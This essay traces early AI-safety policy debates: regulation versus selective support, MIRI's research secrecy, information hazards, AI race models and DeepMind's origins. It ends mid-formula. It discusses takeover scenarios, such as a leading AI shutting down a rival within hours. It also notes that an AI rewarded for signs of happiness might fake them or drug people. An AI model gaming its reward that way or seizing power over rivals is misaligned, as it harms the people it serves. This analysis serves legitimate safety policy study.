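By a rough calculation from his own figure, a ten-year delay would lead to about 550 million deaths, or 9% of the people alive in 2000, even if a successful Singularity would have ended death at once. So the delay would be worthwhile for the people alive then if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than nine percentage points. The case for delay therefore depends on whether extra time makes success more likely.

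### Why he thought delay would make things worse

In June 2001, Yudkowsky compared regulation, relinquishment and selective support in the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*. By then he was worried about unfriendly AI, so he could no longer simply defend technology against its critics. He put a minus sign beside regulation and relinquishment and a plus sign beside selective support.

He thought delay would be harmful because computers keep improving. The more computing power researchers have, the less they need to understand to build an AI. But extra power does not obviously make it easier to build a *Friendly* AI, which he saw as a problem of design and understanding. If safety work stood still while computers improved, the first people able to build an AI would be less and less likely to know how to make it safe. Eventually any good hacker might be able to build an AI, or one might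 even appear by accident.

He also warned that someone who finds every risk of extinction equally unacceptable may reject a policy with a 20% risk in favour of one with a 5% chance of no risk and a 95% chance of a 90% risk. The second policy's overall risk is about 86%, more than four times as high. But the numbers are invented, and a supporter of regulation could just as easily assign the 20% risk to regulation.

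"Relinquishment" came from Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay published in *Wired* in April 2000, Joy argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were so dangerous that humanity should give up some lines of research. Yudkowsky treated the essay as the origin of the idea.

His main objection was to Joy's use of the word "we". He argued that if humanity were united enough to give up AI, it could more easily end world hunger. At most, the United States and many other countries would adopt a ban. Meanwhile, computers would keep improving, and AI would come within reach of countries outside the ban, then of small factions, and finally of "a lone hacker in a basement". He wanted anyone who claimed to be able to turn the world away from computing to get rid of nuclear weapons first, as a test. He allowed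 that public hostility might keep a technology such as human cloning rare, as it has so far, but he thought rarity was not enough for AI, because a single success could change everything.

Regulation demands less unity, and Yudkowsky had different objections to it. He expected legislators to choose rules that sounded reassuring, such as an unbreakable version of the laws that prevent robots from harming people in Isaac Asimov's stories. He thought such restraints would be useless, because designers have already failed if their AI stops wanting to be Friendly. He also thought an official theory of safety would slow the search for a better one. And he did not believe anyone could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI and whose requirements a court could check. He compared this to requiring programmers to build software from well-separated parts, when those who did not understand the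 idea would write code that only looked right.

However, a guarantee is too much to ask of regulation. People keep car safety laws because they reduce deaths, even though they do not prevent every crash.

Yudkowsky preferred to trust the competition between projects. He expected the most advanced ones to have the brightest researchers, who would also be the most likely to solve Friendliness. He thought a review board would help only if at least one of the leading projects was less competent than the board, and that it would cause chaos in all the others.

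This fits badly with the rest of the chapter. If more computing power lets less capable people build AI, the leader may be whoever has the most computers. And if one unfriendly AI is enough to destroy everyone, a board that stopped only the worst project might be well worth the trouble it caused the others.

Yudkowsky favoured selective support, which means choosing the technology one would like to see first and supporting its development. He thought its great advantage was that it works on any scale. A law does nothing until its supporters have enough votes to pass it, whereas a donation to a Friendly AI project helps a little straight away. But the donation helps only if the project is safer than what would have happened otherwise, and donors had little besides Yudkowsky's own theory to judge that by.

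### "Name one specific regulation"

The fullest contemporary reply came from Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) complained that the Singularity Institute ignored the political process. He accepted that individual researchers would have the important ideas, but he expected wealthy organisations to acquire those ideas and use them on computers costing $5 billion, rather than the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. Corporations would give their AIs the goal of making profits, and governments would give theirs the goal of political and military power. Hibbard thought that only a strong public movement, acting through elected governments, could force them to protect everyone else, as public movements had done with cars, household chemicals and pollution.

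Yudkowsky replied the next day that the real danger was somebody destroying the world by accident, not whose interests the AI served. Few people, he argued, want to destroy it on purpose. Anyone who fought over an AI's values without knowing how to instil them was "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He thought people who did know how would find it fairly easy to choose values that were fair to everybody. He added that he could not write rules that would make a project safe unless its researchers already knew enough to write the rules themselves.

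Yudkowsky also listed six assumptions he thought Hibbard was making, and rejected them all. Several have since turned out to be reasonable. One was that an AI's power depends on the computing resources behind it, and that everyone has access to much the same methods. Another was that AI would improve bit by bit across many organisations, rather than in one sudden leap by whichever succeeded first. That describes the past decade well, although AI that helps with AI research could still produce a leap. Yudkowsky had better reason to doubt that developers could reliably give an AI any morality they liked, or that officials could tell from a design whether it was safe.

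His rejection of regulation was not absolute. He wrote that he was worried about AIs that could rapidly improve themselves to superintelligence. If powerful organisations owned programs that could not do this, and governments could understand what was at stake, he might "write it off as ordinary politics".

Later that month he challenged supporters of regulation to name "one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would also improve the chances of a safe Singularity. He said that every supporter so far had failed to do this. Hibbard answered three days later, first admitting that he had no experience of law or politics and that professionals would need to refine his ideas.

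Hibbard's rule covered any machine that could learn and ran faster than a set threshold, which he guessed should be about a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations per second. The machine's only initial goal would have to be human happiness, which it would learn to recognise from faces, voices and body language. Users with harmless purposes could apply for exemptions, subject to inspection.

He offered two ways of enforcing it. Under the stricter one, only the government could develop such machines, as with the Manhattan Project. Under the other, private projects could obtain licences, but would have to satisfy inspectors working inside their design teams that the designs complied. In both cases, the authorities would look for illegal projects through their hardware. Because few factories make chips, manufacturers could build in a device that detected when many powerful chips were working together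 and shut them down unless they had a certificate. Police could also recruit informers, since large projects involve many people, some of whom will fall out with colleagues or take bribes. Treaties and an international inspectorate would cover the rest of the world.

Hibbard acknowledged that regulation might fail. A new kind of computer might give enormous power to anyone with $100 million, or Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire geniuses to build an AI in Kazakhstan.

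The half of the rule that prescribes a goal illustrates what Yudkowsky feared. An AI rewarded for signs of happiness might find it easier to fake the signs, or to drug people, than to make their lives better. Hibbard replaced the design in 2004 with one in which people's expressions of agreement would correct the AI's idea of happiness, according to a note in Yudkowsky's later chapter on AI and global risk. If Congress had passed Hibbard's rule in 2003, the law would have required a design that he abandoned the next year.

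The half about enforcement has held up much better. Enforcement requires officials to know who has the large computers and what they are doing with them, but not how to make an AI good.

Hibbard was also angry about the institute's attitude. He thought it had contempt for democracy because it had contempt for the general public, which reminded him of debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. The charge is partly fair. Yudkowsky mostly argued that voters and officials would be incompetent, but he put very little effort into imagining how they might become more competent.

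### Everyone, most people or one group

Yudkowsky stated his scepticism about politics more generally in a chapter for an Oxford University Press book on global catastrophes. In the draft, which he announced as the new standard introduction to Friendly AI, he sorted ways of reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate (Yudkowsky, 2008).

A unanimous strategy fails if even a few people refuse to take part. He considered such strategies unworkable, though people keep proposing them. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large group, such as a legislature, an electorate or the countries of the United Nations. He thought this could succeed, but usually only after decades of work and some luck. He warned that history books give a misleading impression because they concentrate on the movements that succeeded. A local strategy needs only enough determination, talent and money in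 one place to complete a particular task. He observed that raising $100 million is not easy, but is far easier than changing world politics.

He then applied these categories to technology. Speeding up a desirable technology takes a local effort, slowing down a dangerous one takes a majority, and stopping one completely tends to require unanimity. This restates the case for selective support and the case against Joy.

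Yudkowsky did describe conditions in which ordinary politics would be enough for AI. The first powerful AI would have to be unable to cause a catastrophe by itself, and a majority of Friendly AIs would have to be able to protect people from an unfriendly minority. Legislation could then help, for example by making researchers publish their safety methods or by penalising those whose AIs did damage, and the world would survive the mistakes it failed to prevent.

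Yudkowsky did not expect these conditions to hold, because he thought AI would probably make the sudden jumps that he and Hanson argued about. If one AI worked out how proteins fold three days before its rival, and so invented nanotechnology six hours before it, the leader could use those six hours to shut the rival down. In that case, Yudkowsky argued, it would not help much if most AIs were Friendly, because the first one would have to be. A single team could in principle ensure that, although the technical task would be extremely hard.

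He preferred to prepare for sudden jumps even though he was not certain they would happen. If AI developed slowly, the techniques for making the first AI safe would still be useful, just as a bridge built for trucks can carry cars. But plans that assumed slow progress would fail completely if there was a jump.

That is a good reason to do the technical research but a weaker one to neglect politics, because Yudkowsky himself estimated that the laws needed in a slow takeoff would take decades to prepare. He said that one could switch to a majoritarian strategy if no jump came, but by then much of the time to prepare those laws might be gone.

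Another problem with the local strategy is that any number of groups can adopt it, which would start the kind of race Hanson warned about. The classification tends to obscure this.

### Computers too large to hide

Much of the case against regulation rested on a guess about what it would take to build advanced AI. As late as 2010, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem" that would require new insight. They thought a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce because of AI's benefits and the advantage it would give whoever had it. They still listed research on international cooperation among the work worth funding.

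LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*, an overview of the debate, cites the legal scholar John McGinnis, who argued in 2010 that governments should not try to regulate the development of AGI (AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive tasks). He said AGI research can be done in a garage, without the large infrastructure that nuclear weapons need. He wanted governments to fund safe projects instead. Another legal scholar, Matthew Scherer, replied in 2015 that large corporations and governments were becoming more prominent in AI research, which could make it possible to regulate.

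Scherer and Hibbard were right about this. Companies train the most capable models on many thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that cost billions of dollars and use as much electricity as a city. Very few companies can make the chips. Nobody has built a leading model in a garage, so a government that wants to know who is training one has fairly few places to look.

This also changes the classification of strategies. Yudkowsky assumed that stopping AI would require nearly everyone's consent because computers, unlike plutonium, are everywhere. But if a few factories make the chips that matter, the governments with power over those factories could do a great deal to restrict AI without everyone else's consent. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Smuggling and China's own chip industry have weakened the policy, but there would have been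 little reason to try it if frontier AI could be built with computers that are already everywhere.

Two laws now answer at least part of the challenge of 2003. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. California passed a law in 2025 that applies above 10²⁶ operations and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Both laws use computing power to decide whom to regulate, as Hibbard proposed, but they do not dictate what an AI should want. They are specific, and regulators can impose fines under them, but it is less clear that they meet the other half of the challenge by making a superintelligence more likely to be safe.

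Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop, and he was right that such limits would become outdated. Hibbard's limit of 10¹⁵ operations per second was meant to cover only machines near or above human intelligence, but a single AI chip from 2022 can reach it. The newer laws set a much higher threshold, based on the total number of operations in training. A machine running at Hibbard's limit would need more than 300 years to reach the European threshold. But better methods steadily reduce the computing power needed for a given ability, and a finished model is much cheaper to copy and run than to train. Rules based on computing power may therefore control who reaches a new level of ability first, without stopping others from reaching it a few years later.

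In a way, Yudkowsky's own argument now favours regulation. He feared large computers because people who did not understand intelligence might use them to produce it by brute force. Today's developers train models whose inner workings they understand poorly, using more computing power than anyone had in 2001. By his reasoning, the brightest researchers can no longer be relied on to know how to make their AI safe, and the computers have become practical to regulate. Even in 2008 he wrote that he would not spend much effort opposing limits on supercomputers, since Friendly AI researchers should not need them. He later called for an international treaty.

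His doubts about worldwide agreement have held up better than his doubts about national laws. In 2012 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt suggested that governments might act only after a "Sputnik moment", an achievement that made the possibility of AGI obvious to everyone. They feared that human-level AI might then arrive before diplomats could negotiate an agreement. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was probably the closest thing to such a moment. The EU adopted its AI Act 18 months later, though it had begun work on the law before the release. Four years after the release, no treaty limits how powerful an AI anyone may build.

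### Neither the state nor a single builder

The Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, had roots in the same circle, and its chairman in 2001, Eric Drexler, had praised *Creating Friendly AI*. The group distrusted governments but did not want a small team to take charge either. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, proposed to reduce the dangers by spreading power as widely as possible.

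Peterson and colleagues began from the idea that civilisation is already a superintelligence. It consists of people, companies and machines that make requests of one another, and it can solve far more problems than any individual. Nobody gave it a goal, but because people usually agree to an exchange only if they expect to benefit, it tends to move in directions that help some without harming others. This is close to the spontaneous order that More had admired in 1991. They thought safety efforts should strengthen this process and that nobody should try to replace it with a machine built to a single plan.

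They therefore rejected building one AI with perfect values, which they said would be a "Benevolent Dictator" at best. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, they argued that political thought advanced when people stopped asking who should rule and started asking whether there had to be a single ruler. They added that anyone able to give the first AGI the right goal should also be able to stop it from taking over. They thought it would be better to release many AGIs at once, serving different people and keeping one another in check, because this would avoid having to settle philosophical questions that have divided people for thousands of years.

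They were just as wary of the surveillance that a government might use to find dangerous laboratories. They preferred a network of automatic monitors that would watch one another and reveal nothing to a human unless somebody broke a rule agreed in advance. Their precedent was ThinThread, an experimental system at the US National Security Agency that kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked those protections.

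The proposal takes the danger of concentrated power more seriously than Yudkowsky did, but it depends on several conditions that may not be met. The AGIs could keep one another in check only if computers were secure, and Peterson and colleagues admitted that industry had neglected secure designs known since the 1960s and 1970s. They also agreed that a sudden takeoff was more likely than a slow one. The leading team would then have to share its advantage with everyone else when it could keep it for itself.

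They acknowledged a similar difficulty with their defensive network, to which they saw "no simple answer". If several countries had the design but had not yet built the network, each might strike first for fear that another would. The finished network would hold what they called an effective monopoly of force and use it to keep all dealings voluntary. Like the Sysop, it would resemble a minimal state, and somebody would still have to decide its rules.

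## Why keep the research secret, and what speaks for openness?

The Singularity Institute dropped its open-source plan in 2001 for practical reasons. The argument that openness is itself dangerous developed over the following years. By 2018, it was one of the reasons the institute's successor, MIRI, kept most of its research private.

People use "secrecy" for several practices. A group can hide that a project exists. It can admit to the project but withhold its methods, as most companies do with valuable technology. Or it can publish most of its work and hold back findings that might help someone do harm. A reason for one of these practices often doesn't justify the others. For example, the risk that terrorists might copy a design is a reason to withhold the design, but not to hide the project from the public.

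### From a members' list to closed research

Harvey Newstrom recalled in June 1999 that the Extropians' mailing list was at first open only to paying members, and that its rules forbade them to copy messages to anyone else. Nobody had archived the first discussions. Yudkowsky was appalled and compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria.

Yet he had just set up a restricted list of his own. That April, Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*, invited people working to bring about the Singularity to apply for membership, and said he would approve each member himself. He hoped to mix poor enthusiasts with internet tycoons, and was ready to relax his standards for "any random millionaire" interested in joining. Members had to treat every message as semi-confidential unless its author had marked it public, and he would remove anyone who leaked one. He recommended encryption for truly proprietary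 information.

Some Extropians asked whether they would hear what was going on. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Singularitarians policy*, replied that he was thinking of posting a weekly summary without names or proprietary ideas. He did not want people on the list who were only curious, because he thought members would share less in front of an audience. His email signature at the time included the warning that, unless otherwise specified, "I'm not telling you everything I think I know."

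These are mostly precautions that people take when they hope to start businesses. Yudkowsky wanted members to be able to discuss a bright idea without giving it away, and to mention their income and where they lived. He did not suggest that the ideas could hurt anyone.

By 2011, readers of LessWrong were debating whether to hide much more than that. In July a German reader with a background in psychology posted *Self-improving AGI*, which argued for a "semi-covert" international project. He expected most people to reject AGI once they took it seriously, however well anyone explained it, and he feared violence. He therefore suggested telling the public that the AI was about as intelligent as a human, without mentioning that it could improve itself.

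One commenter answered that secret projects have two problems that their supporters ignore. The first is that almost all code contains mistakes, and more of these survive when fewer people look at it. The second is that secret teams cannot warn one another. If three teams each discover a different way an AI can seem friendly without being so, they are much safer if they share what they know. The commenter added that a project caught lying about its aims would lose the public's trust, and that the post had made its author a liability to any future project. The author accepted both problems and admitted that a leak would be "absolutely fatal", but he did not change his mind. The post's vote score stayed close to zero, which suggests that few readers agreed with him.

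MIRI never adopted anything like this. In November 2018, Nate Soares, then its executive director, publicly announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

Soares was trying to find the concepts needed to state precisely the problem of AI alignment, the task of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. He did not know whether such concepts would also help people build more powerful AI, and he illustrated the uncertainty with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, makes the answer more trustworthy but does not make the computer any faster. If MIRI's ideas were like that, it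 should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but researchers relied on it to develop the programs that can. If MIRI's ideas were like probability theory, publishing them might bring dangerous AI closer, and it could take years to find out.

He also had a psychological reason. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose dangers they had not yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where they knew nothing would get out. The new policy let them have an idea first and worry about publishing it later. Soares also thought outsiders would lose little, since half-finished thoughts are rarely useful to other people. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which few scientists needed to read once James Clerk Maxwell had reduced electromagnetism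 to a few equations.

Soares acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit, raise money and get outside criticism, and that its results would no longer speed up other people's work. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial and said they were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier.

It is reasonable to wait, because an organisation can still publish later but cannot make published research secret again. However, Soares acknowledged that the longer MIRI waited, the less time others would have to build on its work, and the more likely they were to waste effort rediscovering it. The evidence that secrecy helped people think is also thin, since it consists of reports from MIRI's own researchers. If a closed programme fails, other researchers do not learn which approaches to avoid.

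*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists what Yudkowsky would require of anyone building an AGI. He drafted the list in 2017 for an AI researcher who wanted to know what a good project would look like. One requirement is "research closure", the ability to confine ideas and code to a trustworthy part of the organisation. Another, according to MIRI's copy of the list, is security strong enough to stop Russian intelligence, for instance, from taking the code or enough information to recreate it within a year. The project also needs a trustworthy chain of command, a commitment to the common good, plenty of resources and a heavy emphasis on alignment. MIRI said in 2017 that it knew of no project that met all these conditions.

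The list includes both closure and trustworthy command, but the two are in tension. A closed project is only as safe as the people who run it, and closure hides much of the information outsiders would need to judge those people.

The list stayed private for five years. Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained in the comments that the staff had wanted to release it for some time, but had never revised it to their satisfaction. They published the old draft in 2022 because they had become less sure of the best way forward and hoped more candid discussion would help. By then, Bensinger wrote, Yudkowsky and Soares felt their own alignment research had failed.

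### What makes true information dangerous

Much of the vocabulary for this debate comes from Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

He distinguished several ways this can happen. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is a *data hazard*, because an attacker needs the details. An *idea hazard* is dangerous even without details. Once physicists knew that splitting atoms might make a bomb, capable people could work out the rest, and the first explosion showed everyone else that it could be done. An *attention hazard* can arise even from facts available in any library. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and experts narrow the search when they announce which one worries them most.

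For an AI company, the data would include a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Guarding the weights does nothing about the other hazards. If a company boasts of a new ability but hides the method, its competitors still learn that the ability is achievable.

Bostrom also warned that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because people infer that a secret must be valuable. His example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. The atomic bomb is a more serious example. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project.

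In a passage on military research, Bostrom asked whether a country that is already far ahead should try to get further ahead. If it can keep only about one generation of weapons secret from its rivals, inventing new generations faster does not widen its lead and only hurries both sides towards more destructive wars. He concluded that such a country might do best to advance as slowly as it could while keeping an acceptable lead. The same reasoning should worry an AI company that expects secrecy to protect its lead while it develops the technology at full speed.

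Bostrom was cataloguing the harms of information and said he was not weighing them against its benefits, so his definition cannot show that any particular result should stay secret. Supporters of restriction usually argue for secrecy from precedents in biology. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites the Asilomar conference of 1975 on combining DNA from different organisms and the dispute that began in 2011 over experiments with the H5N1 bird flu virus. It adds that AI could produce dangerous knowledge too quickly for anyone to contain.

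Both precedents are poor examples of scientists keeping a secret. At Asilomar, biologists agreed in front of journalists to limit their experiments. In the bird flu case, an American advisory board asked two journals to leave out the details of how researchers had made the virus spread between ferrets. A few months later the board reviewed revised versions and reversed its advice, and both papers appeared in 2012. Biologists seem to have found it easier to agree on which experiments to avoid than on which results to withhold.

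### A race in which ignorance is safer

Another argument for secrecy is that a race to build AI may become more dangerous as competitors learn more about one another. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) were surprised to find this tendency in a simple mathematical model of teams racing to create the first AI.

Each team in the model has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*. It then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and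 colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose there are two teams, with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, and neither team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Each then has an even chance of winning. If both are completely safe and one lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, it now runs a 1% risk of disaster, which cancels the gain, so neither team has a reason to lower its safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

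If each team now learns its own capability, a weak team knows that it will probably lose unless it takes risks. In equilibrium each team sets its safety at half its capability, so a team with a capability of 1 accepts a 50% chance of disaster if it wins. The more capable team always wins, and its safety is two thirds on average, so the overall risk of disaster is 33%.

If both teams know both capabilities, the risk depends on the gap between them. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and wants to keep its safety at 0.8. Its rival could then win by choosing a safety level just below 0.5, and would do so because it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster and prefers almost any chance of success. The leader therefore has to lower its own safety to 0.3, where the rival could not win even with no precautions. This leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk is 42%.

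The table gives the risk of disaster in this example and in three others, worked out from the same formulas.

| Teams, enmity and maximum capability | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
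| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The model is a weaker argument for closed laboratories than it might seem. Secrecy could reduce the risk in the main example from 42% to 33%, but not to zero, because a laboratory can hide its capability from its rivals but hardly from itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that developers effectively did not know their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be. That is much less true now that companies test their models constantly.

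Secrecy can also raise the risk, from 42% to 56% in the third row, where enmity and the maximum capability are lower. A leader that knows it is comfortably ahead can be careful and still expect to win, but under secrecy it doesn't know how far ahead it is. Halving the enmity in the main example helps more than secrecy does, since it lowers the risk from 42% to 23% even when everyone knows everything. Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can interfere with building trust, so hiding capabilities might well increase enmity, which adds more to the risk than openness does.

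The model also leaves out time, since each team chooses once and cannot respond when a rival slows down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that keep deciding whether to continue. Once the danger outweighs the profit from going further, a firm can stop, knowing that its rival will see this and stop too. If the news travels too slowly, both firms may race forever, and disaster is then certain. The paper also finds that more transparency hurts in one range, when firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, because faster news can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

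In a second model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the firms can slow down and speed up again whenever they like, and a firm's newest capabilities stay hidden until it releases them. The longer they stay hidden, the bigger the lead a cheating firm can build before its rival reacts, and the harder it is for the two to keep to a safe pace.

Learning that a rival is strong can lead a team to take more risks, but learning that a rival has slowed down may allow the team to slow down too. A laboratory that hides everything prevents both effects.

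There is a little evidence from real people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a game in which players chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind over at least five rounds. Players turned to the unsafe kind when they fell behind. This fits the idea that a team which knows it is weak will cut corners, although nobody in a game risks an actual disaster. There is probably also an influence from racing to secrecy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing makes developers more secretive, and that this makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

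### Open about what?

Bostrom returned to the subject in a 2017 article, "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development". By then OpenAI had been founded on a promise of openness, which it later largely abandoned. Bostrom considered openness about source code, scientific results, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately.

He thought the short-run effects of openness were mostly good. Once someone has written a program, it costs almost nothing to let another person use it, so more people benefit if it is free. Companies might have less reason to invest in research they have to give away, but many publish anyway, partly because good researchers want to work where they can publish.

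The long-run effects were harder to judge. Openness would probably bring advanced AI sooner, which might be good for people alive today, some of whom would otherwise die before they could benefit from it. Future generations have less reason to care when the technology arrives than whether it arrives safely. Openness would also make it harder for one small group to monopolise AI, which Bostrom counted as an advantage.

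Bostrom's main worry was that openness could leave the leading developer too little time for safety work. A company that is two years ahead can spend one of those years on safety and still finish first. If it has published its methods and is only a month ahead, any safety measure that adds more than a month will make it lose the race. Openness about code and science could therefore put the most careful developer at a disadvantage when care matters most. But he thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good for both present and future people.

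This argument holds only if the leader uses its lead to work on safety. It could just as easily use the lead to build the next model, and if its work is secret, outsiders will struggle to tell which it is doing. Bostrom's categories are also hard to separate in practice. Researchers developed a method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, partly as safety research. The method then helped turn language models into successful commercial chatbots, the kind of result Soares had worried about.

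Later proposals follow Bostrom in distinguishing between kinds of disclosure. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a four-level disclosure ladder designed to separate openness about evidence from openness about capabilities. A company could then let others check the tests behind its safety claims without releasing anything that makes misuse much easier. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) goes further and argues that openness about the models themselves lets more people examine how they work.

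At present, outsiders often cannot do either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, test and protect most of the advanced models, especially those used only internally, though it accepts that some confidentiality is necessary to protect trade secrets. But a company can easily describe a trade secret as a safety precaution, or keep quiet about an embarrassing incident for months, and outsiders have no good way to tell.

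### Who would notice a mistake?

Wei Dai argued against a small closed team partly by analogy with cryptography. The 2011 commenter had made a similar comparison, noting that cryptographers assume an unpublished system is insecure.

The encryption method OCB2 shows how long a mistake can last even in published research. The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway published it in 2004 with a proof of its security, and it became part of an international standard in 2009. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu, researchers in Japan, found a flaw in the proof that allowed an attacker to forge messages. Within weeks, other cryptographers extended the attack to decrypt messages as well.

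Once the first flaw was public, experts worked out within weeks how bad it was, and a closed team could hardly match that. But nobody had noticed the flaw for 14 years, although the proof was short and many people had good reason to check it. Publishing the design of a superintelligence might not reveal its mistakes in time either. The analogy therefore supports waiting, as Wei Dai recommends, at least as strongly as it supports publishing.

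Cryptographers lose little by publishing a good cipher, because it stays secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An AI developer who publishes a method, however, helps every reader build the same thing. One compromise is to show the work to independent experts who agree to keep it confidential. Soares wanted MIRI to be able to share findings with other closed safety groups, which would provide some checking, though far less than cryptographers get.

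Having several closed teams creates a further problem, which Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas called the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 article. Suppose five independent groups each have an AI that they could switch on, and that doing so would be a mistake. Each group judges carefully and has only a 10% chance of getting it wrong. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. With twenty groups, it is 88%. The group that acts will tend to be the one that has underestimated the danger most.

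The 41% figure assumes that the groups' errors are unrelated. Groups that have read the same papers may make the same mistakes, which would lower the chance that at least one of them goes wrong. But the problem remains, and secrecy makes it worse. A group that knew the other four had decided not to go ahead would have a strong reason to reconsider.

The curse is also a reason not to publish carelessly. In one of the article's examples, scientists have accidentally created a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. Bostrom and his co-authors recommended that people in this position give weight to the rest of the group's views, even when they are confident in their own judgement. Following this advice requires telling others about the findings, so a group can keep them from the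 public but not from everyone who might disagree.

### How long can a dangerous finding stay secret?

People who withhold a single dangerous finding often intend to publish it later. Those who find a flaw in software usually tell the manufacturer privately and publish after giving it time to fix the problem, often 90 days. A weakness in a widely used cryptographic method is harder to handle because no single manufacturer can repair it, and replacing the method everywhere may take years. The people who need to replace it have to know that something is wrong, but telling them could also alert attackers.

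It is also hard to know how long a secret will last. Mathematicians at a British intelligence agency invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, in the early 1970s. The agency kept it secret until 1997, but American academics had published the same idea by 1976. Researchers at IBM discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers in about 1974 and kept it secret at the request of the US National Security Agency. It remained unpublished until around 1990, when two Israeli cryptographers described it. That secret was useful because IBM had meanwhile designed the main American encryption standard to resist the attack. If an AI model found such a weakness today, its developer could probably not count on 15 years of secrecy, because competitors with similar models might soon find it too.

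## How did DeepMind grow out of this circle?

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, and sold it to Google less than four years later. Legg had followed the arguments about superintelligence for a decade. Hassabis and Suleyman came from outside this circle, but all three founders depended at first on money from Peter Thiel. Hassabis and Legg approached him at a Singularity Institute conference.

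### Shane Legg

Legg, a New Zealander, came across Yudkowsky's ideas in 2000, at about the time he was working for Webmind, a New York company co-founded by Ben Goertzel. He later suggested "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel as the title of a book, and the phrase caught on. Most of the evidence for Legg's first contact with Yudkowsky comes from people's memories, but there is a written record by 2008, when the two men were arguing in public.

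Legg took his doctorate in Switzerland under the computer scientist Marcus Hutter and defended it on 17 June 2008 (university notice, USI, *Machine Super Intelligence*, 2008). His subject was AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. Because AIXI isn't told what kind of world it is in, it considers every world that a computer program could generate and that fits what it has observed so far, giving more weight to worlds with shorter programs. It then takes the action that would bring the most reward on average. No real computer could run AIXI, since there are infinitely many programs to consider. Legg's thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), examined how closely real programs could approach such an agent, and ended by discussing what superintelligent machines would mean for the world.

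Legg and Hutter also turned the model into a measure of intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π)

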